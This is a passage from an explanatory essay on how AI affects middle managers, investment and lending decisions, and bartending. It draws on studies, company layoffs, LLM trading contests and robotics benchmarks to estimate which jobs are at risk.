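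Babina and colleagues suggest that AI helps employees solve problems they would once have passed up to a manager. Something similar happened when GitHub, a website where programmers share code, released its AI coding assistant, Copilot, in 2022. In *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024), Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues followed 187,489 developers of open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, for two years. GitHub had ranked these developers and given Copilot free to those on one side of a cut-off. Developers just above and just below the cut-off were otherwise similar, so differences between them probably came from Copilot.

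Developers with free access shifted from coordination to coding. Core work, such as writing code, rose by 12 percent as a share of their tasks, and managerial work, such as discussing bug fixes and reviewing requests for changes, fell by 25 percent, according to LaMontagne in *Beyond Productivity*. A fall of that size would take managerial work from 20 of every 100 tasks to 15.

Copilot was built to help write code and not to manage projects, so the drop in managerial work needs explaining. Hoffmann and colleagues use a model in which a developer divides a fixed amount of time between coding and management. If the developer values the two equally, the time spent on management is

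m = H / (1 + p^(1−σ))

where H is the total number of hours, p is the cost of coding relative to management, and σ measures how readily the developer swaps one for the other. With ten hours and p = 1, management takes five. Suppose Copilot halves the cost of coding. If σ is 2, management falls to 3.3 hours, because the developer takes the chance to code more and coordinate less. If σ is ½, it rises to 5.9 hours, because more code brings more to coordinate. The results match the first case. Developers also worked more on their own, apparently asking Copilot questions that they would otherwise have asked each other.

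These developers were programmers who had ended up doing more management than they wanted, and none of them lost a post. GitHub's *Inside the research* also reports that the effects were strongest in the first year. An employer might also require coordination that volunteers can skip. Frank Nagle, one of the researchers, worries that less collaboration will lead to less mentoring, so some of the managerial work that disappeared may have been useful.

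### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

*AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of employees surveyed by the consultancy Korn Ferry said their companies had trimmed management layers in 2025. That figure does not show how many managers left or why. Coinbase and Block explained their cuts in unusual detail.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, announced in May 2026 that it would cut about 700 people, or about 14 percent of its staff. In an email to employees, reprinted in Markets Media's *Coinbase Reduces Staff by 14%* (2026), chief executive Brian Armstrong said the company would have at most five layers below the top, and some leaders would have 15 or more people reporting to them. Coinbase would no longer have "pure managers", because every leader would also have to do the team's own kind of work. Armstrong's reasons were that AI let engineers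 finish in days what had taken a team weeks, and that the cryptocurrency market was down. Coinbase's revenue had fallen by 31 percent in the first quarter, according to Prof G Media's *AI Is Coming for Your Manager*.

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, made a much larger cut in February 2026, dismissing 4,000 people and going from over 10,000 employees to just under 6,000 (Fortune, 2026). Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI tools and flatter teams had made this possible. Dorsey and Botha explain the theory behind the cut in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*. They argue that layers of management exist because one person can lead only a few others, so large organisations from the Roman army onwards have needed people to carry information up and down. Because Block works remotely and records nearly everything it does, an AI system can keep an up-to-date picture of what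 each team is building and what is holding it up, and anyone can consult it without asking a manager.

Under this plan, Block has three roles and no permanent middle management. Specialists build and run the systems. Other employees each take charge of a problem, such as merchants leaving the service, for a limited time and can draw on several teams to solve it. Player-coaches do the same work as their colleagues and help them develop, much like the team leaders that Herzog wanted firms to keep. Dorsey and Botha write that Block is at an early stage and that parts of the plan will probably break. They also acknowledge that earlier attempts to do without hierarchy went badly. Spotify returned to more conventional management as it grew, and many people left Zappos, an online shoe shop, when it abolished managers' titles.

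Over-hiring is another likely cause of Block's cut. The company grew from 3,835 employees in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022 (Small, 2026, *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People*). Critics accused Dorsey of "AI-washing", or using AI as an excuse for cuts that a company would have made anyway. Block's share price had also fallen by 40 percent since early 2025. The Decoder notes that the company had capped its headcount at 12,000 in November 2023, well before it credited AI. Fortune reported that Dorsey admitted to over-hiring, partly by building separate organisations for Square and Cash App, but said that Block had fixed that duplication in 2024 and that over-hiring did not fully explain the cut.

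Even after the cut, Block had over 50% more employees than in 2019. Over-hiring could therefore explain the whole cut, though AI may still have played a part. A better test will come when these companies grow again. They should bring back the management layers as revenue recovers if a market slump caused the cuts, but should be able to expand without them if AI has replaced the managers' work.

Meta may already be bringing back some managers. *The rise of the Silicon Valley player-coach* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the company had spent a year telling managers to write code, and that one of its new engineering teams had 50 employees for each manager. By September 2026, Meta was asking some engineers in an important AI division whether they would like to lead teams again, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta bet that AI would shrink its management ranks* (Tronco, 2026). This is one division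 of one company, but one would expect such a reversal if software had taken over less of the managers' work than Meta had hoped.

None of these accounts compares the managers who lost their jobs with the workers who did. The cuts at Coinbase and Block both included many people who managed nobody, and some managers kept their jobs by going back to coding. The cuts therefore show that companies want fewer layers of management, but not that managers are replaced before the people they supervise.

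### Fewer managers, larger teams

One reply is that companies always want fewer layers of management, then find that they needed the managers they cut. Prof G Media calls management the connective tissue of an organisation and argues that chief executives who hired too many people are using AI to raise their share prices. On this view, software lets each manager supervise more people but doesn't remove the need for managers. The OECD survey offers some support. Among managers whose firms used the tools, 60 percent reported a greater need for analytical skills and 32 percent a greater need for social skills, such as listening and resolving conflicts.

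However, this offers managers little job security. Suppose each employee needs three hours a week of scheduling, checking and reporting from a manager, and two hours of coaching and discussion. A manager with a 40-hour week can supervise eight people. If software takes over the scheduling, checking and reporting, the same manager can supervise 20. A company with 400 employees could then cut its managers from 50 to 20 and still give employees as much coaching as before.

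The actual change has been smaller. The average American manager had 12.1 direct reports by early 2026, up from 10.9 in 2024, according to Gallup figures that Nusca cites. If every manager has s direct reports, then N front-line workers need roughly N/(s − 1) managers across all layers. For 10,000 workers, that means about 900 managers instead of 1,010, a drop of 11 percent. This estimate is rough because a few very large teams can raise the average. The Gallup figures also do not separate AI from other reasons for cutting managers. At Meta's ratio of 50 employees to a manager, a manager working a 40-hour week could give each employee at most 48 minutes.

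Such a drop is hard to confirm with official statistics. The standard American classification of occupations groups managers by function, such as marketing or finance, and has no category for middle managers. It usually counts people who lead a team of professionals and do similar work themselves as members of that profession. If a manager at Coinbase starts coding again, the statistics may show one fewer manager and one more programmer, even though that person still leads the same team.

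For managers who keep their jobs, the effect of automation depends on which task the software takes over. Yokoi (2023) describes a study of how automation changed senior financial controllers' involvement in company strategy. These controllers collect figures from across a company and help draw up its budget. When companies automated routine reporting, newer controllers became more involved in strategy and long-serving ones became less involved. When companies automated budgeting, which takes more judgement, long-serving controllers became more involved and newer ones less.

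Yokoi suggests that newer controllers found it easier to use the time that automated reporting had freed because they had less fixed ideas about the job. Software could do only part of the budgeting, and experienced controllers knew better which parts still needed a person. This explanation is a guess, and being involved in strategy doesn't guarantee a secure job. Language models can now draft both the report and the budget, so if the explanation is right, they could change which managers benefit.

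## Can AI decide where money is invested?

Simple rules already decide where more than half the money in American investment funds goes, and statistical models approve or reject many ordinary loans. Language models have done much worse so far, and most have lost money in public trading contests. There is little sign that either kind of software is putting professional investors out of work, partly because clients pay investors for more than choosing investments.

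Capital allocation consists of four kinds of work: lending, budgeting inside a company, choosing shares and bonds in public markets, and investing in private companies, which includes venture capital. They differ in how much evidence a model can learn from. A bank knows which of its past borrowers repaid, and a large company's shares change price every few seconds. A venture capitalist may make only a few dozen investments in a career and wait ten years to find out whether a start-up was a good one.

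### Lending and company budgets

Since the 1990s, American lenders have relied on credit scores and automated underwriting for most ordinary mortgages and credit cards. A model estimates the probability p that a borrower will default. If the lender earns $60 when a borrower repays and loses $600 when a borrower defaults, lending is profitable on average when

60 × (1 − p) > 600 × p

which means that p must be below about 9 percent.

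In 2013, Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation for loan officers at 98 percent, yet the United States still has roughly 300,000. Loan officers find customers, collect documents and help applicants whose circumstances do not fit the standard categories. A committee of people usually still decides on large business loans.

Companies have a standard rule for choosing projects too. They add up the cash a project should bring in, discount later years at an interest rate r, and subtract the cost:

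net present value = C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … − cost

Suppose a production line costs $100 million and should bring in $30 million a year for four years. At an interest rate of 8 percent, its net present value is −$0.6 million, so the company should reject it. If the division head forecasts $31 million a year instead, the value becomes +$2.7 million and the company should build it. Any spreadsheet can do this calculation. It is harder to judge whether to believe the division head, who wants the production line and knows the market better than head office does. AI could check how accurate the division's earlier forecasts were, but finance directors and controllers also have to question people and sometimes refuse them money.

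### How index funds replaced stock picking

The biggest change in public markets came from index funds, which follow a rule that requires no judgement about companies. An index fund holds shares in every company on a published list, in proportion to each company's total market value. If three companies are worth $50 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion, a fund with $100 holds $50, $30 and $20 of their shares. If the first company doubles in value, so does the fund's holding in it. The proportions are still right, so the fund does not need to trade.

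Index funds work because other investors have already set the prices. The economist William Sharpe explained in 1991 why index funds also tend to beat those investors. If index funds own half the market and the market returns 8 percent, they earn 8 percent before fees. The other half must also earn 8 percent on average before fees, because the two halves make up the market. Active managers, who choose investments themselves, charge more, so their clients earn less on average.

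Index funds hold 53.7 percent of American long-term fund assets, or $21.9 trillion, according to the Investment Company Institute's *Active and Index Investing, June 2026* (2026). Their share is 63.8 percent among funds that invest in American stocks, but 38.2 percent among bond funds. These figures cover just part of people's savings, since registered funds manage 24 percent of American households' financial assets, according to the institute's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* (2026).

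Quantitative funds go further than index funds by using models to pick investments, for example by ranking shares on their recent price trends. People design the models and decide how much risk to take, while software chooses most of the trades. The Institute's monthly figures don't list quantitative funds separately. They count those that don't track an index as active. Automated advice services, often called robo-advisers, ask clients about their age and goals, then assign them a mix of funds and rebalance it by rule. These services mostly buy index funds, so much of their clients' money is already counted in the index funds' share. They manage far less money in total than index funds do.

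### An AI analyst for 3,300 funds

In 2025 Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh tested how much better active managers could have done with public information alone. Their "AI analyst" used market data from 1980 to 1990 to learn how 170 variables, such as credit ratings and the tone of company filings, related to later share performance. It then adjusted the portfolios of about 3,300 American mutual funds from 1990 to 2020 (Walsh, 2025, *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*).

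Each quarter, the AI analyst sorted shares into ten groups by expected performance. Where it could, it replaced a fund's weaker holdings with similar shares that it expected to do better. It sold the worst holdings and put the money into an index fund. It kept each fund's risk and number of shares roughly the same. At the end of the quarter, the portfolio went back to the human manager's actual holdings, and the AI analyst started again.

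The human managers had earned an average of $2.8 million a quarter in alpha, the return above a suitable benchmark. The AI analyst's changes added $17.1 million a quarter, and the AI beat 93 percent of the managers. It did about as well when it built a portfolio from scratch. It relied mainly on simple variables such as company size and trading volume, so its advantage came from combining ordinary data in complicated ways.

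According to CXO Advisory's *“Hire” an AI Analyst?* (2025), the AI analyst was a random forest, not a language model. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers retrained this one each year on the data available up to then, so it could not have known future prices. But the standard version of the random forest dates from 2001, and computers in 1990 were far slower, so managers in the early years of the test could not have used the same method. A firm could perhaps have found some of the same patterns by hiring enough analysts.

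Even a perfect back-test (a test of a strategy on past data) does not show that everyone could have earned the gain. By Sharpe's arithmetic, one investor can beat the market only if another falls behind it. If 1,000 funds had each gained $17.1 million a quarter this way, other investors would have had to earn about $68 billion less a year. The funds would also have competed for the same shares, raising prices before most of them could buy. Noh told Walsh that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used the tool.

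The total gain available from trading information also appears to be limited. *The Value of Information* (Kadan and Manela, 2026) estimates it at about $3.5 million a year for the average American stock, or 0.04 percent of the market's total value. Investors pay about 0.67 percent a year in fees in search of better returns. A single fund's gain from the AI analyst, about $68 million a year, would use up the value of information in about 20 average stocks. The two estimates come from different methods, and high-frequency data may miss gains that build up over months, but the gap is large enough to make it doubtful that thousands of funds could have earned such gains at once.

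### Why language models need live tests

A language model may have memorized what happened during the period on which researchers test it. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Without seeing any data, it got the direction right 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common direction. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar test on earnings announcements, in which the model received only the company's stock symbol and the dates. The model correctly predicted the direction of the share's move relative to the market for 59.2 percent of announcements from before its training data ended and 53.3 percent of later ones.

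Small errors in timing can also make a losing trading rule look profitable when it is tested on past data. Wang tested a rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. When the test matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32 percent a trade. When it used the headlines' actual publication times and traded at the next market opening, the rule lost 0.07 percent a trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed, which the first version treated as if traders already knew them.

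Claims that AI has beaten the market in historical simulations therefore need care. In July 2026, PYMNTS reported in *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* that eight of the bank's agents had beaten both a standard mix of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds and the bank's own rules-based model. Hiding company names reduces the problem of memory but does not make models win consistently. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes a test by Tsinghua University researchers that hid the names of Chinese companies. One model gained 85.3 percent and another lost 24.2 percent, while the market index rose 36.9 percent.

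### Trading contests with real prices

Live contests avoid the problem because nobody knows what prices will do next. The best known is Alpha Arena, where the American company Nof1 gives language models real money to trade without human help. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives the results of the first round, and ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes the second, in which eight models each traded under four sets of instructions.

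Later tests have been larger and longer. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed 3,505 accounts in which users gave an AI agent their own money to trade on the platform DX Terminal Pro. *Testing AI in the Real World* (HKU Business School, 2026) reports on ten models in Hong Kong that each started with $100,000.

| Contest | What the models traded | Outcome |
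|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, October–November 2025 | Cryptocurrency futures, for 17 days | Two of six models made money; results ranged from +22% to −63% |
| Alpha Arena, November–December 2025 | Tokens that track US technology shares, for about two weeks | 6 of 32 results were profitable; the models together lost about a third of the money |
| DX Terminal Pro, February–March 2026 | Small cryptocurrencies, for 21 days | 16.2% of accounts made money |
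| HKU Business School, from April 2026 | Mainly currencies, for six weeks | Results ranged from +9.9% to −15.1% |

Frequent trading was expensive. The median account on DX Terminal Pro ended with about 49 percent of its starting value, and the platform charged 2.3 percent for each trade. At that rate, 15 rounds of buying and selling with the whole balance would halve an account even if prices never moved. In one part of Alpha Arena's second round, Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 trades, while the most profitable model, Grok 4.20, made 158.

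The rankings are weak evidence of skill because these contests are short. DeepSeek's model came second in the first Alpha Arena, and a later version came last in Hong Kong. Wang tried to separate skill from luck by running six small and mid-size models 91 times through three periods of the American stock market. Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in a random setting, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. No run had a statistically significant alpha.

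In 2026, up to 11 November, the models in Wang's tests earned between −0.6 and 8.1 percent on average, while an S&P 500 index fund returned 12.1 percent. A simple rule that followed price trends earned 19.0 percent. The models kept much of their money in cash, so they gained less when prices rose. In a replay of the 2020 crash, they had 69 percent of their money in shares at the peak and 14 percent at the bottom, so they missed much of the recovery.

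Proving skill takes a very long time for anyone. With one year of data, the standard error of alpha in Wang's tests was about 7.2 percentage points. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so someone with a true alpha of 2 percent a year would need about

(2 × 7.2 ÷ 2)² ≈ 52 years

of results to show it clearly. The same problem helps human managers keep their jobs, because clients can't easily tell skill from luck. Most active managers also trail the market, as ThinkAdvisor notes. The contests therefore do not show that the models are worse than professional investors. To replace a manager who lags the market, software only has to do no worse at a lower price, and index funds already meet that standard.

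Improving AI models may not be enough to make them invest well. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) compared 21 models in live markets and found that their scores on general tests did not predict how well they traded. Barton and colleagues gave leading models 416 real trading situations and could not tell them apart by the quality of their decisions. One reason may be that prices already reflect what a good analyst can work out. ThinkAdvisor reports that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68 percent of the time in late 2025, but a share can fall after good earnings if investors had expected even better ones.

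Public contests may also understate what AI can do. The models usually lack a hedge fund's private research and fast trading systems, and Jim Moran, who tracks the contests, expects they would do better inside one. Alexander Izydorczyk of NX1 Capital says anyone whose AI strategy starts to work will keep quiet about it. The strategies people can read about are therefore more likely to have failed.

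For now, language models seem more useful for carrying out an investment policy than for finding profitable trades, and somebody still has to decide whether the policy is sensible. When Wang told a model to hold 30 percent in cash in uncertain markets, it cut the share of money in stocks by 30.3 percentage points.

### Judging start-ups

Simon expected computers to take over investment decisions because they would be much faster than executives, but venture capital depends little on speed. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) tested language models on material from a start-up competition and a leading accelerator, which trains and funds new companies. It found that the models could write and evaluate business strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors.

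This is good evidence that AI can do the first reading of a business plan, which takes up much of a junior investor's time, but weaker evidence that it can find the next great company. Investors are often wrong about start-ups, so matching their opinions is a low standard of accuracy, and a model can do it by learning the same prejudices. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* presents AI as an addition to the tools that firms already use for strategy.

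Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued on a podcast in 2025 that his profession might outlast nearly all others. According to Futurism, he called the work an art and said it was possibly "quite literally timeless". As evidence, he said that even great venture capitalists miss most of the best companies. He reasoned that if picking start-ups were a science, somebody would eventually get eight out of ten right.

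But a low success rate shows only that start-ups are hard to predict, not that people predict them better than software. If success is mostly luck, a cheap model that picks as badly as a venture capitalist would be good value. Andreessen has a stronger argument in the work that follows an investment, which a model that ranks business plans doesn't do. Fortune reports that he described much of the job as psychological analysis, including how to keep founders from falling apart under pressure.

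Andreessen also has a financial interest in the claim. His firm raises money from clients who pay it to choose start-ups, and it has invested widely in AI, as Gizmodo points out. A forecast that AI will do everyone's work but his helps both the firm's fundraising and its AI investments. Axios' *VC balances AI potential with avoiding its own extinction* (2025) calls the argument self-serving and notes that venture capitalists are funding technology that could replace them.

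### What else clients pay investors for

An investor who picks the right start-up earns nothing from it if the founder takes someone else's money. The most promising founders can often choose between several investors, and they may prefer one who can introduce customers or who has helped a friend's company. After investing, venture capitalists sit on the boards of the companies they back, help to hire executives and sometimes replace the founder. If every firm had the same excellent model, they would all want the same start-ups, and personal connections might matter more.

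Fund managers also have to raise money, and they usually earn more in fees by raising it than by investing it well. A fund with $1 billion that charges 1 percent a year earns $10 million. If its manager's choices add one percentage point to the return, clients gain $10 million, but the annual fee rises by only about $100,000. Persuading clients to invest another $1 billion raises the fee by $10 million. Hedge funds and venture funds commonly take a share of profits as well, so their pay depends more on results, but they also have to raise money first.

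Like company boards, clients want someone to blame. A pension fund's trustees can dismiss a manager who loses money, but if a model's trades lose money, members may ask why the trustees trusted software. According to ThinkAdvisor, JPMorgan and the hedge fund Balyasny use AI for many kinds of work, but the industry still generally keeps a person involved in decisions to trade real money.

AI may replace some of an investor's staff even when the investor's own job is safe. A venture partner whom founders trust may need fewer junior staff to read business plans, and a fund manager with loyal clients may need fewer analysts.

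### Jobs and pay in investment management

The available evidence does not yet show such job losses. *Mutual Funds in the Age of AI* (Zhang, 2024) measured funds' use of AI by the kinds of people they hired. Funds that used more AI earned better returns, but AI had a negligible effect on how often fund managers left. We can infer little from this about how many analysts work under them, and language models have improved greatly since then.

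Analysts whose employers invest in AI tend to update their earnings forecasts sooner after a company files its annual report. They also put more effort into finding private information and start covering more companies. AI appears to be augmenting their work, much as spreadsheets did when they made analysis cheaper. The median pay of American financial and investment analysts was about $101,000 in May 2024, roughly twice the median for all workers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of financial analysts to grow over the decade to 2034. Employment of portfolio managers is harder to track because official figures group them with other kinds of manager.

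Price competition has put more visible pressure on the industry. The Investment Company Institute's *Mutual Fund and ETF Fees Remained Near Historic Lows in 2025* (2026) reports that average fees on equity mutual funds fell 62 percent between 1996 and 2025. This average falls when funds cut their fees and also when investors move to cheaper funds. But the money in these funds grew many times over in the same period, so managers could charge a much smaller percentage and still earn more in total.

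Many active funds have also survived. The United States had 8,721 of them in June 2026, compared with 2,590 index funds, though the average index fund was about four times as large. In May and June, investors withdrew an average of $26 billion a month from active funds that hold American shares. At that rate, and with no change in prices, these funds would take about 28 years to run out of money. Across active funds of all kinds, investors withdrew $7.8 billion in June, but total assets still grew by $85 billion as prices rose. Because fees depend on assets, a long fall in share prices could eliminate more fund managers' jobs than any trading model has so far.

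## How hard is a bartender to replace?

Machines can take an order, mix a standard cocktail and charge the customer. They are still bad at clearing dirty glasses in a crowded room, and some customers go to a bar partly for the person serving them. Robot bars opened in 2014, a year after Frey and Osborne rated bartending likely to be automated, but these bars have mostly been tourist attractions.

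### A shift behind the bar

The table divides a bartender's shift into tasks and gives the most capable machine in commercial use for each.

| Task | Machine | What it leaves to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Taking orders | Phone app or tablet | Customers who don't know what they want |
| Payment | Card reader or app | Cash and disputed bills |
| Mixing and pouring | Dispenser or robot arm with a set menu | Garnishes and unusual requests |
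| Handling glasses and stock | None that works in an ordinary bar | Collecting glasses, changing kegs, filling fridges |
| Cleaning | Dishwasher | Loading it, wiping tables, sweeping up broken glass |
| Checking age | Identity-card scanner | Doubtful cases |
| Judging sobriety | Breath tester, which bars seldom use | Nearly all of it |
| Calming trouble | None | All of it |
| Company | Chatbot | Customers who want to talk to a person |

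Taking orders and payment are information tasks, and cheap software does them well. Automating the work with glasses, stock and cleaning requires a robot, because these tasks involve picking things up and moving them. The last four tasks depend to varying degrees on the server being human.

A scanner can read a driving licence, but deciding whether a customer has had too much to drink is harder. Slurred speech is difficult to hear in a loud room, and it may come from a disability. In many American states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable for harm the customer then causes. The owner therefore wants a person to make that decision and answer for it. The need for someone accountable is also an argument for keeping human chief executives.

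Automating only some of these tasks can still eliminate jobs. Suppose that taking orders, handling payment and mixing drinks fill half of every bartender's time. A nightclub with four bartenders could hand those tasks to machines and manage with two, while a pub with one person on duty would still need that person. Job losses would therefore come first in large, busy venues, for the same reason that saving managers' time threatens middle managers more than the chief executive.

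### Robot bars at sea and on land

The best-known robot bars are on cruise ships. Royal Caribbean opened its first Bionic Bar, with two robot arms, on Quantum of the Seas in 2014. Passengers order on a tablet. The arms collect spirits and mixers from bottles hung upside down above them, shake or stir the drink, and slide it across the counter. They can make two drinks a minute and up to 1,000 a day, according to Royal Caribbean Blog's *Bionic Bar* (2023).

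Human attendants clean the robots' bar, restock the bottles, fix minor faults and mop up when an arm spills something. Drinks cost the same as at the ship's other bars, and the automatic 18 percent gratuity goes to human staff. My Cruise Stories' *Bionic Bar on Symphony of the Seas* (2022), a passenger's account, describes the robots pouring "rather sloppily" into plastic cups. They had no blender, so anyone who wanted a frozen drink had to find a human bartender.

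*Robot Bartenders on Board!*, a teaching case from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, adds that the bar's layout makes it impractical for people to take over when the robots break down. Passengers then have to go to the other bars, which get busier.

Nine Royal Caribbean ships had a Bionic Bar by 2024, but the company began removing them in 2026. Royal Caribbean Blog (2026) reports that a tiki bar called the Pesky Parrot has replaced the one on Harmony of the Seas, and Cruise Fever lists the same change for Ovation of the Seas. Royal Caribbean Blog's *Royal Caribbean's Harmony of the Seas just began a major upgrade* (2026) says that the robot bar "hasn't aged well" and that many passengers would welcome its removal. Many guests had tried it once for the novelty, then gone elsewhere. Still, both ships entered service in 2016, so these bars lasted about ten years, a respectable run for an attraction.

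The Italian company that built the arms, Makr Shakr, also supplies bars on land. MIT Technology Review's *Future of Work* reports that the robot at the Tipsy Robot in Las Vegas cost more than $1 million and could make up to 120 drinks an hour, at $12 to $16 each. Market Watch's *Rise Of The Robots* gives a maximum of 80 drinks an hour. Makr Shakr later released a model for $115,000, and the company's product page lists a dispensing system that raises the maximum to 250 drinks an hour. In November 2021 the company opened its own bar in Amsterdam, which it promoted as contact-free during the pandemic (Southan, 2022, *Makr Shakr opens robotic bar in Amsterdam*).

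Demand seems to have limited these robots more than speed has. They served 4.5 million drinks worldwide between the company's commercial launch in 2017 and April 2026, according to Globetrender's *Makr Shakr's Robi humanoid bartender delivers live service* (2026). Together they averaged roughly 1,400 drinks a day, not much more than a single Bionic Bar can make at full capacity. The arms must have been idle much of the time, even allowing for the early years, when there were few machines, and the pandemic, when many venues closed.

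Fortune (2022) describes two other companies' designs. Yanu is a robot bartender, and Cecilia.ai is an animated woman on a screen who takes orders and recommends drinks. Each can serve up to 100 drinks an hour. Yanu's Alan Adojaan reported resistance in the United States from unions and lobby groups opposed to automation.

Makr Shakr's newest machine, Robi, has a humanoid body. A person guides its movements with virtual-reality equipment, and the system records them as examples from which Robi learns to do the task by itself. Such examples are scarce for manual work. Makr Shakr introduced Robi in a short film, which is not evidence of how well it would work in a busy bar. The company intends Robi to work beside human staff, not replace them.

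### Changing the bar instead of copying the bartender

Automation more often succeeds by redesigning the work than by imitating a worker, as Robi does. In Langlois's example, carpenters still assemble houses with hand-held tools, but machines make the plywood. Canned cocktails similarly move the mixing to a factory, which makes thousands of identical drinks, and the bartender only has to open the can.

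Horn & Hardart opened the first American automat, a restaurant without waiters, in Philadelphia in 1902. Customers put nickels in a slot, opened a small glass door and took out a sandwich or a slice of pie. The company still needed cooks, cleaners, cashiers to hand out nickels and people to refill the compartments. The last Horn & Hardart automat closed in New York in 1991, while restaurants with waiters stayed in business.

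But fast-food chains also outlived the automat, and most of them have no waiters either. They avoided table service more cheaply by having customers queue at a counter and carry their own trays. The automat's main idea, that diners would serve themselves if the food was quick and cheap, became normal even though its machinery disappeared. Ordering kiosks now do part of the cashier's job in many of the same restaurants.

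Self-service beer taps go further, removing ordering, pouring and payment from the bartender's work without a robot. Staff check the customer's age and hand over a card or wristband that unlocks the taps. A meter measures each pour, and the customer pays by volume. Many systems lock again after a set amount until someone checks that the customer is fit to continue. One attendant can watch a whole wall of taps.

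Self-service taps and canned drinks are probably a greater threat to bartenders' jobs than robot arms, because they are cheaper and have fewer parts that can fail. But somebody still has to collect the glasses, clean the tables and deal with customers who fall asleep. An owner can remove some of this work by using plastic cups or asking customers to return their glasses, but this may make the bar less pleasant.

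### What robots could do by late 2026

If a bar owner cannot eliminate a task by redesigning the work, automating it requires a robot that can handle varied objects. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a model for this purpose that turns camera images and instructions into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable model of this kind.

In the test that attracted most attention, humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany picked up loose metal brackets and placed them in containers, succeeding 96 percent of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). One model tracked the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The project was a proof of concept, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind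 did not disclose the number of trials, their length or the speed of the line.

The same model did worse on tasks closer to bar work. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that it took down a hanging cup and set it on a table in 75 percent of attempts, up from 29 percent for the earlier model. It swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 percent of attempts, which the earlier model had never managed to do.

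These rates would cause trouble in a bar because errors add up. Suppose that serving a drink takes five steps, that each succeeds 96 percent of the time and that the robot can't recover from a mistake:

0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one drink in five would go wrong. At 75 percent a step, about three in four would.

General-purpose language models can also control robots by writing and running code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this with a simulated humanoid that had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised every task five times, kept only its notes and code, then attempted the task in ten new rooms. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, while Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

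GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at three tasks: playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. These accounted for almost half of its successes. On the other seven tasks, it succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts. All the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into a washing machine. The models reliably walked to where they had to go, so a robot with these skills could cross a bar to a table of empty glasses, but it would seldom get one into the dishwasher.

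Tests on real robots show the same weakness, but also very fast progress. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026) describes tests by the robotics company XDOF in which a model controls two robot arms and attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in all 143 previous attempts.

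On a harder set of real-robot tasks, the best language model finished only one in ten, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, while a bartender on the median wage earns about $8 in that time. Playground, whose business is evaluating robots, calculates that if progress continues at its pace since September, the best model will finish nine in ten within a year, taking about three minutes and costing $12 for each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter by then.

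The faster projection extends three months of results over the next twelve, so it is highly uncertain. Playground's measurements suggest that the leading companies have begun training their models specifically to control robots, which could mean either a lasting change or a single jump. Even three minutes is a long time for one task while customers are waiting.

### Why a crowded bar is harder than a production line

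A factory can arrange the work around the robot. At Mercedes, the brackets come in known shapes, the containers sit in known places, and the assembly line uses the parts in a known order. Managers can light the area well and keep people out of it. If the robot drops a bracket, the bracket does not shatter or splash the next one, and the robot can pick up another.

Picking up used glasses is easy for bartenders but hard for robots, an example of Moravec's paradox. Customers leave glasses anywhere in the bar, half full, with lipstick on the rim or a napkin stuffed inside. Many robots measure distance with cameras that detect reflected light, but light passes through clear glass or glances off it. The glasses are also fragile and often wet.

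A robot bartender would also have to work safely around other people. Makr Shakr uses sensors that stop its robot arms when anything enters their working area. That works when customers stand on the far side of a counter, but human bartenders share a narrow space and reach past one another all evening. If someone reached into the robot's area three times a minute and each stop lasted five seconds, the robot would be stopped for a quarter of the time. A slower, weaker robot could safely keep moving near people, but it would serve fewer drinks and might not be able to lift a keg.

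The order of work also keeps changing. Within a minute, a bartender may notice an empty ice bucket, a customer who has waited too long and an argument starting by the door, and have to choose which to deal with first. Language models could plausibly help with that choice if they had input from cameras and microphones around the room, but someone would still have to act on it.

### When customers want a person

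Some customers would prefer a human bartender even if a robot did everything well. In experiments published in 2021, Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni found that people's preference for human over robotic labour is stronger for products with symbolic value, those that express something about the buyer. They think this is because buyers want such products to be unique and expect human work to make them more distinctive.

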